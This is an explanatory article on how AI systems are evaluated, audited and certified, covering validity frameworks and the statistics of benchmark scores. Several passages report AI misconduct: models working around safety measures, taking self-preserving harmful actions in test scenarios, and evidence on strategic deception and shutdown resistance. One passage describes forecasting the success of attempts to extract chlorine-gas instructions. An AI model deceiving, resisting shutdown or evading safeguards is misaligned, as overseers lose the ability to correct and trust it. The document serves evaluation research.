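# Evaluating AI systems before and after release, and when evaluations and certificates can be trusted

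## Evaluations, audits and certificates: what each one is

An AI evaluation is a procedure for finding out what an artificial intelligence system can do, how it behaves or how likely it is to cause harm. Evaluations are run by the companies that build AI systems, independent research groups and government institutes. In many evaluations, the tester gives the system a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark, and counts the right answers, as in an exam. Other testers try to provoke the system into dangerous behaviour, which is called red teaming, or study how people use it in their work. Audits, certificates and accreditation add another layer of checking. Industries such as food and finance relied on them long before AI.

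Developers use evaluations, audits and certificates to decide whether to release a product, hospitals and banks use them to decide whether to buy it, and regulators use them to decide whether it complies with the law. These people usually rely on a claim, such as "this system is safe for use in clinics", and the claim tends to cover more users, more tasks and a longer period than the test did. The question for any test or certificate is therefore what must be true for it to give a reason to believe the claim made from it.

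### Models and systems, developers and deployers

A model is the trained network, which turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Almost everyone uses a model as part of a system, which also includes its instructions, its tools, the filters that block certain requests and the user interface. The European Union's AI Act makes the same distinction. Under Recital 97, a model is an essential component of a system but becomes a system only when other parts, such as a user interface, are added.

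Whether a model is tested with or without safeguards determines what the result shows. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released Claude Mythos 5, a fully capable model with limited distribution, and Claude Fable 5, which *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes as a public version with safeguards. A test in which Mythos 5 writes a working cyberattack does not show whether Fable 5 would give one to a member of the public, because the safeguards might prevent it. A refusal from Fable 5 also reveals little about what the underlying model can do. Developers therefore test more than one version. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran most tests on the final version with its safeguards and some on a "helpful only" version without any, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results released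 with the model.

The developer builds the model or system, and the deployer uses it in a particular setting. A hospital that buys a chatbot to answer patients' questions is a deployer, and a company that builds a chatbot and uses it to serve its own customers is both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also counts as developers the companies that significantly extend an existing model, by training it further or giving it major new tools. The EU AI Act calls most developers "providers". Under *Article 3*, a provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

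The developer knows how it trained the model, while the hospital knows its patients, its staff and what harm a wrong answer could do. European rules similarly separate the testing of models from the testing of systems. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that makers of general-purpose models can sign, covers the models that pose the widest risks, but not systems. The AI Act applies conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements, to high-risk systems. A buyer may therefore have good evidence about the model but none about the product.

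### From a score to a claim

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) breaks the path from a test to a claim into four steps, with a small example from mathematics.

- The instrument is the tool that gathers the observations: a set of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.
- The measurement is the value that comes out. The system answers 15 of 20 problems correctly, so its accuracy is 75%.
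- The evaluation is an interpretation of that value in context: a system that solves three-quarters of these problems is proficient in competition-level algebra.
- The claim is what someone then asserts or decides on the strength of it, for example that the system has human-level mathematical reasoning.

Each step after the measurement adds something that the score does not contain. The 75% describes only the system's results on twenty problems. Calling the system "proficient" also requires a standard of proficiency and some reason to think that the twenty problems represent the rest of competition algebra. Claiming human-level reasoning requires much more evidence, because such reasoning includes common sense, adaptability and the ability to monitor one's own thinking, and olympiad problems reveal little about any of these. The claim that the same system could solve linear algebra questions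 from a textbook needs far less additional evidence than the claim of human-level reasoning.

Salaudeen and colleagues call accuracy on textbook questions a criterion, because a tester can measure it directly, and reasoning a construct, because a tester can only infer it from indicators. The further a claim goes beyond what the tester measured, the more evidence it needs. Validity, of which there are several kinds, is how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score. A score that doesn't support a broad claim may still support a narrower one, so evaluators can often fix an overstated claim by narrowing it, without changing the test.

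Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, reduces the check to three questions: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? Legal duties can depend on the answers. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by the risk they pose to society at large. Makers of models in the higher-risk class have many more obligations, but the classification is of little use if the benchmarks do not track that risk.

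All this starts from the developer's claim, but an examiner can start elsewhere. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, separates two kinds of inquiry. In the first, the examiner checks whether a system performs as its maker claims, within the limits its maker states. The answer is often a yes or a no, and American consumer protection law already provides remedies against false commercial claims. In the second, the examiner judges the system by criteria independent of the maker's claims, such as whether its outputs discriminate unlawfully. Checking claims alone is a weak test because the company chooses what to claim and can pass easily by claiming little.

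### Who examines what, and what they issue

Writers on AI use "evaluation", "assessment" and "audit" loosely. *Conformity assessment* (2020), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, collects the stricter definitions used in the older field of product testing. These depend largely on who does the work. A first party provides the product or is itself the thing under examination. A second party has a user's interest in the product, as a purchaser does. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. Control matters more than who employs the auditor, so an outside consultant who carries out a company's internal audit on its behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work.

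| Activity | Who does the work | What they examine | What they issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The developer, the deployer, an outside evaluator or a government body | The properties of a model or system, or of the organisation that runs it | Scores and findings, often in a system card or a research paper |
| Audit | A qualified examiner, internal or external | A system, its records or an organisation's practices, against stated claims or requirements | An audit report with its scope, conclusions and reasons |
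| Certification | An independent certifying body | A product, process, service or organisation, against a standard | A certificate, valid for a stated scope |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body, usually a national one | The competence and impartiality of a certifying body or laboratory | Formal recognition for specific kinds of work |

An evaluation can be an open-ended look at what a new model does, while an audit, under the ISO/IEC definition, checks against requirements set before it begins. Brundage and colleagues define "frontier AI auditing" more narrowly, as third-party work at the most advanced AI companies that draws on deep access to non-public information and covers a company's security and decision-making as well as its models. Calling something an audit does not guarantee any of these features. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) records warnings from respondents to its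 public consultation that audits can become box-ticking or "audit-washing", in which weak criteria make a system look better than it is.

ISO/IEC use "certification" for a third party's statement that a product conforms to specified requirements, and "declaration" for a company's own statement. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. Separate certifying bodies do that, so a certificate does not carry ISO's authority, although buyers sometimes assume it does. Certifying bodies can themselves be checked through accreditation. This is optional, and ISO says that a body without it is not necessarily disreputable. A certificate gives assurance that the product met the specified requirements, but it is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

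### When tests happen, and what each one decides

Tests occur at six points in a system's life. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026, illustrates most of them.

During training, developers save copies of the model, called snapshots, and test them. The results help them decide whether to continue as planned, change course or prepare extra precautions. Early signs from Mythos Preview pointed to very strong general capabilities, and Anthropic was worried enough to add a check it had never made before.

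A model can do damage before any customer uses it, because staff let it write code and work on the company's own computers. A test before employees get wide access informs the decision to allow this. Anthropic held back an early version of Mythos Preview for a 24-hour review. According to *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of part of the system card, a team of specialists in alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend), interpretability (what goes on inside it) and security pursued about a dozen lines of assessment in parallel. They found no evidence that the model had coherent aims of its own that conflicted with its makers', and internal use began on 24 February 2026. The review missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly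 all the severe incidents occurred on earlier internal versions.

Tests before public release help developers decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview itself and also gave it to outside groups, including government organisations, to examine risks such as cyberattacks, loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided against general release. Tests can also lead developers to fix problems before release. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems, which developers addressed before launch.

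In a staged release, the developer first gives a few users access to the system and uses what happens to help decide whether to widen access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. It planned to use what it learned about the model to help decide how to release later models and what safeguards to give them.

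Once a system is in general use, much of its evaluation relies on complaints, incident reports and logs instead of tests. The AI Act calls this post-market monitoring. Under the definition in the European Commission's text, providers use it to decide whether they need to take corrective or preventive action immediately. That action can go as far as a recall, which for software may mean disabling it. Providers also need to monitor use inside their own companies. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use, it found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1, a later model, worked around safety measures.

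New training, rewritten instructions or an extra tool each produce a somewhat different system, so the old results may no longer hold and the developer may have to test again. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every finding come with the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions are no longer met. The AI Act has a higher threshold. A change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. Many changes that could change a test score would not meet that definition.

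### Why neither side of release is enough

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that testing before release can stop a harm before it reaches anybody, and that problems found early are cheaper to fix. But testers have to guess who will use the system and for what. This is harder for a chatbot than for most products because chatbots are designed to be open-ended, the same input can produce different outputs, and some risks, such as an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, may develop only after long use. Weidinger and colleagues cite a finding that, as of December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people and systems interact.

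After release, evaluators can observe what happens in actual use instead of guessing, but the evidence comes from the people exposed to the risk. If a harm is rare, many people may use the system before anyone notices a pattern.

Medicine regulators require evidence from both before and after a drug's release. Developers have to test a drug in stages, to limit the danger to vulnerable patients. Regulators continue to receive reports of adverse events once the drug is in use, because it is nearly impossible to foresee side effects in groups that the trials under-represented, or uses that the regulator never approved. In the United States, such reports helped reveal cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The authorities responded by issuing a warning and adjusting the recommended dosage for the most affected group, males aged 12 to 17.

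Aircraft makers first test a design in simulation, where a failure kills no one and destroys no hardware. This works to the extent that the simulation resembles flight, and well-tested physics gives engineers good reason to believe that it does. AI testers have no comparable theory of how closely a set of invented conversations matches the ones the public will have.

Developers can compare a system's benchmark results with what monitoring finds after release. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of AI-written code that passes its benchmark because it runs correctly, while monitoring shows that users often misunderstand it and apply it wrongly. The developer can then add a readability test and run it before the next release.

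## How a test result supports a claim

Salaudeen and colleagues ask the examiner to write down the exact claim and decide whether it concerns a directly measurable criterion or a construct. The examiner then compares the claim with what the test measured. If the two differ, the evidence has to show that the measurement supports the claim.

Sometimes a test measures almost exactly what the claim describes. If a developer claims that a model answers multiple-choice physics questions accurately, and tested it on such questions, the examiner needs to check only that the questions cover the subject and that the result holds wherever the claim is meant to hold. Often, though, a score on one exam is used as evidence of performance on another, and someone has to show that the first score predicts the second. Claims about constructs such as reasoning or trustworthiness are the hardest to support because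 no score measures them directly, so the examiner needs several kinds of evidence that the score reflects the construct.

### The five kinds of validity

Salaudeen and colleagues take five kinds of validity from psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational testing.

| Kind of validity | Question for the examiner | What can go wrong | Evidence that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Important topics are missing, or one skill dominates | Experts compare the questions with the whole subject and look for gaps |
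| Criterion | Does the score agree with a trusted standard, or predict a later outcome? | The standard is itself poor, or all the scores are too similar to reveal a relationship | Correlations with an established exam or with later performance |
| Construct | Does the test measure the intended property, and only that? | Memory, language skill or test-taking tricks drive the score | Comparisons with tests of the same property and of different ones |
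| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | The test used unrepresentative people or unrealistic conditions | Repeat tests with other groups, formats and conditions |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | Some groups lose out, or developers train models to pass the test | Studies of real effects and feedback from the people affected |

Construct validity has three parts. A test has structural validity if its parts relate to each other as the theory of the construct predicts. It has convergent validity if its scores rise and fall with other measures of the same construct. It has discriminant validity if its scores do not simply track something else, such as memory.

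Consequential validity concerns the use of a score more than its accuracy. An employer might read an AI system's high exam score as general competence and replace staff with the system when it is unsuitable for their work, even though the exam measured what its makers intended.

Every claim needs content and external validity. How much work the other kinds require depends on the claim.

### One olympiad score, two claims

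Someone might conclude that the system that solved 15 of 20 olympiad problems can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. Accuracy on textbook questions is a criterion the tester did not measure, so criterion validity matters most. A tester could give both sets of questions to a range of models and see whether the models that do better on the olympiad problems also do better on the textbook questions. If they do, a new model's olympiad score is a reasonable guide to its textbook score.

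This requires no theory of mathematical reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues follow the measurement specialists Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who argued in 2007 that the evidence should suit the purpose of the test. On this view, a reliable prediction is enough for this use, even if nobody can say what ability the olympiad measures.

The tester still has to check content validity. Salaudeen and colleagues think the inference is reasonable because olympiad problems often involve undergraduate techniques, including linear algebra. That seems generous, since the contest's problems come mainly from school-level algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics. The overlap with a chapter on matrices may be small, so the tester should measure the correlation rather than assume it. External validity matters too, because textbook questions may require routine calculations where olympiad problems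 require ingenious proofs. For this claim, the tester can also give the system the textbook questions themselves. This measures what the claim is about directly, so the tester only has to check content and external validity.

Now suppose that someone concludes from the same score that the system has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. There is no shortcut for this claim, and it needs all five kinds of validity:

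- **Content.** The problems would have to cover the whole range of human reasoning, well beyond competition mathematics.
- **Construct.** The tester needs an account of the skills that make up reasoning and a test whose results reflect that structure. The scores should agree with other measures, such as experts' assessments of the system's reasoning, and the tester has to rule out memorised solutions and mere verbal fluency.
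- **Criterion.** The score should predict results on other accepted tests, for example of common-sense reasoning.
- **External.** The ability should survive a change in the type of problem and the way it is presented.
- **Consequential.** If developers chase olympiad scores, they may neglect other reasoning skills.

"Expert level" also implies a threshold, and someone has to justify where it lies. Even a perfect measurement leads to a false claim if the threshold is in the wrong place. The system may reason as well as any mathematician, but the olympiad score alone does not establish that.

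### Three claims from a science benchmark

Stanford HAI applies the same method to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer only 65% of the questions correctly. Some developers present high scores as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. Stanford HAI considers three claims that someone might base on such a score.

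- *The system accurately answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences.* GPQA mostly supports this claim, because experts selected the questions and the format resembles real exams.
- *The system accurately answers graduate-level questions across specialised sciences.* This needs more evidence, such as questions from medicine and engineering and questions with open-ended answers.
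- *The system has general reasoning ability.* GPQA largely fails to support this. A developer would need to show, for example, that scores track results on real graduate exams and that the ability extends to logic puzzles or philosophical arguments.

These ratings are judgements, and even the people who made them are not fully consistent. The Stanford brief treats GPQA's results as generalising to other graduate-level assessments. The longer paper by Salaudeen and colleagues, who include everyone who wrote the brief, calls this unverified because nobody had compared GPQA with other multiple-choice science tests. The paper's position is safer because it identifies the missing comparison.

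It is also unclear how much GPQA measures reasoning and how much it measures knowledge. GPQA tried to separate the two by giving the questions to people who could search the web. If searching does not help much, the questions probably require more than looking up facts. But these people worked under time limits, which may have made the questions harder in ways unrelated to reasoning.

The gap is even wider if a hospital takes a GPQA score as evidence that a system can diagnose patients. The hospital would need separate support for three inferences: from the score to scientific reasoning, from scientific reasoning to medical reasoning, and from medical reasoning to correct diagnoses.

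### Where these ideas come from

Construct validity entered psychology in the 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association was working out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Two committee members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which the field still uses. Testers need construct validity when they want to measure a quality that has no accepted measure. They don't need it when they only want to make a prediction. For example, an employer who tests workers with wooden blocks doesn't care whether they can handle blocks, only whether the score predicts something useful.

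Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would be no relationship.) The scores can be used to predict sweating without deciding what the test measures. But if someone says that it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it might measure academic ambition. More evidence helps to decide between them. In the example, scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of the students' tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. We would expect this pattern if the test measured anxiety, but not if it measured ambition.

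The reasoning depends on a theory of how anxiety relates to other traits and to observable behaviour. Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a nomological network. When a prediction from the theory fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment. They conclude that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

AI testers do not have such a network, which Salaudeen and colleagues call a missing piece, and they may never have one. In *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, Hathcoat (2013) reports broad agreement that education and the social sciences have never found the law-like relationships Cronbach and Meehl envisioned. Claims about an AI system's "reasoning" therefore rest on a looser theory than the original method required.

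The psychologist Samuel Messick later brought the different kinds of validity together under construct validity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) summarises his 1995 account, which divides construct validity into six aspects and names two main threats to it. One is that a test can leave out part of the construct, as an olympiad leaves out common sense. The other is that scores can depend on something irrelevant, such as having seen the answers. Salaudeen and colleagues keep the five kinds of validity separate, partly because a single standard built around constructs can undervalue a test that is simply useful for prediction.

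### The case for making validity a property of the test

Messick and most of his successors treat validity as a property of an interpretation of a score. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue instead, in *The Concept of Validity*, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. A thermometer meets this definition because temperature is real and changes in it move the mercury. Hathcoat explains that, on this account, a test is either valid or invalid, and whether to use its scores for a particular decision is a separate question.

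Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to investigate how the attribute being measured produces the score, instead of collecting correlations with other attributes. This is useful for evaluating AI. Suppose two models get the same olympiad score, one by working out the answers and the other by recalling them. If the second model has also memorised the other mathematics tests, correlations between tests will not reveal this, but studying how it reaches its answers might. Under this definition, anyone who claims to measure "reasoning" in a model must also show that the model has such an attribute.

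Buyers and regulators still need the claim-centred view, because a test could be valid in Borsboom's sense and yet measure an ability that matters little for a hospital's patients.

### What benchmark makers do in practice

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how well published benchmarks meet these standards. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, held between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then went through the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Their main findings were:

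- 78.2% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most gave readers no way to judge whether a difference between models was due to chance.

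The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared the new benchmark with others that measure something similar.

One weakness was reusing material because it was convenient. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well the model handles large numbers.

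The percentages are approximate. Each paper had one main reviewer, and when pairs of reviewers examined the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference. These limits could shift the figures by several points, but they are unlikely to account for the finding that five papers in six used no statistical test or uncertainty estimate.

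Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested convergent and discriminant validity in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight with unusable results, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Two reasoning benchmarks should produce similar rankings, and each should resemble the other more than it resembles a knowledge benchmark. But rankings were often as similar between the two groups as within them. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias, often agreed only weakly. How a benchmark collected and scored answers predicted its similarity to other benchmarks better than the concept it was supposed to measure did.

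Accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ may depend on a model's reasoning ability as well as its bias. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The passage doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases, so a developer may present better reasoning as lower bias.

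Desai and colleagues note that a general ability that helps with every task could make reasoning and knowledge scores move together even if the two are distinct. They also note that safety benchmarks may agree weakly because "safety" covers several different properties, not because the benchmarks are poor. As intended, benchmarks that measure whether a model refuses harmful requests were clearly distinct from those that measure whether it refuses harmless ones.

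### Applying the framework to loss of control

The EU's Code of Practice lists loss of control among the risks that makers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) used the framework to judge the research on this risk. It defines loss of control as developers no longer being able to predict or steer a system reliably. The paper examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, resistance to shutdown and a model's ability to copy itself to other machines.

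Three of the authors rated each study's construct, content and external validity as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient, and settled differences by majority vote. They left out criterion validity because no trusted standard exists for these properties, and consequential validity because they were judging claims rather than how people use the evaluations. A study with any "insufficient" rating counted as speculative. Otherwise, the ratings determined whether the study made the property weakly or highly plausible, or weakly or highly implausible if its results pointed the other way.

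Six of the eight properties, including strategic deception and resistance to shutdown, were rated "weakly plausible". The evidence on self-copying was rated "speculative" because the only two studies reached opposite conclusions. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated "weakly implausible". These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the likelihood of a loss of control.

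Research on shutdown shows why so many ratings were cautious. A 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues placed 16 models in invented crises where a harmful act was the only way for the model to preserve its goal. Models acted to preserve themselves, but Uuk and colleagues note that the set-up may have prompted them to solve the problem they were given, rather than revealing a desire to survive. This is a question of discriminant validity, and repeating the scenario with more models would not answer it.

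The labels also depend on who assigns them. Stricter scoring changed the verdict on situational awareness to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible". Salaudeen and colleagues offer no method for combining ratings, so Uuk and colleagues had to devise their own. Their evidence covers systems available up to mid-2025, so the verdicts do not extend to models released since.

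No study achieved high external validity. For the most dangerous abilities, that may never change, because a fully realistic test of whether a model can escape and copy itself would risk letting it do so. Weak evidence is a reason to look for better evidence, and Uuk and colleagues warn against using it to dismiss the risk.

### What a flawed test can still show

Salaudeen and colleagues do not dismiss tests that fall short of these requirements, since such a test may still support a narrower claim. A benchmark maker could object that no test will ever satisfy all the requirements, and Salaudeen and colleagues agree that validation never ends. Psychologists, for example, are still revising intelligence tests after more than a century.

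GSM8K is a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid measure of performance on such problems, although they criticise it for lacking an analysis of the errors models make and think some models have probably seen its questions in training. They are more doubtful when people treat the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

Narrowing a claim makes it more accurate but may make it less useful. A hospital that learns only that a system answers multiple-choice science questions well still does not know whether to use it with patients. How much more evidence the hospital needs depends on the harm a mistake could cause. Salaudeen and colleagues would accept fairly light evidence of reasoning for a system that plays puzzle games, but they want strict conditions and independent replication for one that helps decide which patients to treat first.

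## How many tests a claim needs

A system that answers 400 of 500 questions correctly scores 80%. On another 500 questions of the same kind, it would probably score slightly higher or lower by chance. Anyone who bases a claim on the score needs to know how much it could vary this way.

### The margin of error

Count each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0, and let p be the share the system would get right over all questions of this kind. A single answer differs from p by 1 − p with probability p, and by p with probability 1 − p. The average squared difference, or variance, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). If the questions are independent, the variance of the average of n answers is p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is its square root:

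standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. With this many questions, possible scores form a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, so the margin at 95% confidence is about 3.5 points either way. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions.

That margin applies to a claim about questions *like* those in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released in February 2026 by NIST, the US government's standards institute, calls this "generalized accuracy", as opposed to "benchmark accuracy" on the test questions alone. A claim about only those 500 questions has a smaller margin, because it doesn't depend on which questions happened to be chosen. So there can be good evidence that two models differ on a benchmark but not that they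 would differ on similar questions. A hospital needs to know generalized accuracy, because its patients will not ask the benchmark's questions.

The bell curve is a poor approximation for small tests. For the system that solved 15 of 20 olympiad problems, the formula gives a range of 56% to 94%. If the system had solved all 20, the margin would be zero, wrongly implying that it could never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests of systems whose true accuracy was known. Even with 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval instead. The Wilson interval is 53% to 89% for 15 out of 20, and 84% to 100% for a perfect score. Small tests are becoming more common because expert labelling is expensive. One legal benchmark of 510 contracts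 cost an estimated $2 million.

### Questions that come in groups

Benchmark makers often write several questions about one passage, or several versions of one problem. A system that misreads the passage may get every question about it wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Suppose each score in a group of m questions has variance σ², and any two of the scores have correlation ρ. The group's total score then has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², where the second term comes from the covariances between pairs. This is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance for independent questions, a factor statisticians call the design effect.

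If the 500 questions come in 50 groups of 10, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 3.7, about 1.9, so the margin of error widens from 3.5 to about 6.7 points. The 500 questions give the same precision as about 135 independent ones.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured how much the standard error grows on real benchmarks when the calculation accounts for groups of related questions. It tripled on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and nearly doubled on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in different languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%.

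In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) had a small mathematics model answer sets of 100 school problems. When every problem came from a different template, the standard deviation of scores across sets was 2.7 points. When each set used ten variants of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the target score only about half the time. But results on programming tasks from the same software project had a correlation of only about 0.04, so testers cannot assume the same correlation for every benchmark. They can estimate it from the test results if the test has many groups of related tasks. For tests with few groups, Qiu recommends using earlier results on the same benchmark.

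### Comparing two models

Developers often claim that a new model is better than an old one. For a long time, researchers put the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be due to chance. Miller borrowed methods for checking this from other experimental sciences, and later researchers tested and extended them.

One method is paired comparison, which uses the difference between two models' results on each question. Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 77% on the same 500 questions. If we treat these as two separate experiments, the margin of error on the 3-point difference is about 5.1 points, so A's lead could easily be luck. But both models probably missed many of the same questions. Suppose both were right on 370 questions and both wrong on 85, while only A was right on 30 and only B on 15. The difference is then zero on 455 questions, and the margin of error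 shrinks to 2.6 points, which is smaller than A's lead.

Models also give different answers to the same question from one run to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in several set-ups on 500 programming tasks, ten times each. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied when they used the setting that should make a model's output predictable. A developer who runs each task once and reports a 2-point improvement may have had a lucky run.

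Repeated runs also show how reliable a system is. One agent, a system that uses tools to carry out tasks in many steps, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. The 52.9% figure is relevant to claims about what the agent can do, while the 15.5% figure is relevant to what a customer can depend on.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that variation in a model's answers to the same question usually affected results more than the choice of questions. Testers can reduce this variation by averaging several answers to each question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models must typically differ by 11 points for the result to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question and averaging their answers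 lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Detecting smaller differences would require more questions.

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists. Testers can use it to plan the size of a test in advance. Miller's formula, when random variation between answers is negligible, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ω²/δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the tester wants to detect, and ω² is the variance of the question-by-question differences between the models. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. With ω² at 1/9, a plausible value, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 independent questions, and detecting a 1.5-point difference takes nearly 3,900.

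A test with low statistical power can make a model look safe. Suppose a developer claims that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one because a test found no significant difference. If the test was small, it would probably have missed a difference even if the new model were worse. To support the claim, the confidence interval has to exclude any increase in danger large enough to matter.

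*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends doing a power analysis, repeating trials and reporting uncertainty. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments and the EU.

### When a test finds no failures

Safety claims often concern failures that never occurred in the test. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with seeing no failures, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

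This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. At 100 million conversations a day, that would mean up to 30,000 failures a day. Lowering this upper limit to one failure a day would take 300 million trials without a failure. The same arithmetic determines how many miles a driverless car would have to drive to show that it is safe. The true rate may be far below the upper limit. The calculation assumes that the tester fixed the number of trials beforehand, and repeated checks over time need a different calculation.

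The bound can be wrong if the trials do not resemble real use. Suppose all 10,000 trials were short conversations, but 1% of real conversations are long ones in which the user keeps pressing for a forbidden answer. If the system gives that answer in a tenth of the long conversations, the overall failure rate is at least 0.1%, more than three times the calculated limit. Another million short trials would lower the calculated limit without revealing the problem. Related trials also weaken the bound. If the tester made the 10,000 prompts by rewording 100 originals, and all versions of a prompt succeed or fail together, there are only 100 independent trials and the limit is 3%.

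### Forecasting failures from near misses

The rule of three counts every harmless answer equally, although some prompts come much closer than others to producing a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to forecast risk at a larger scale:

1. Collect a sample of prompts, such as 1,000 attempts to obtain instructions for making chlorine gas.
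2. Estimate the probability that each prompt produces the harmful answer. The tester can sample many answers to the same prompt, or calculate the probability of one particular harmful sentence from the model's own word probabilities.
3. Take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities. In a sample of 1,000, these are the riskiest 1%.
4. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). According to extreme value theory, the statistics of record events such as floods, the highest scores should often rise in a straight line as the logarithm of the number of prompts increases. Fit that line to the ten scores.
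5. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release, and convert the result back into a probability.

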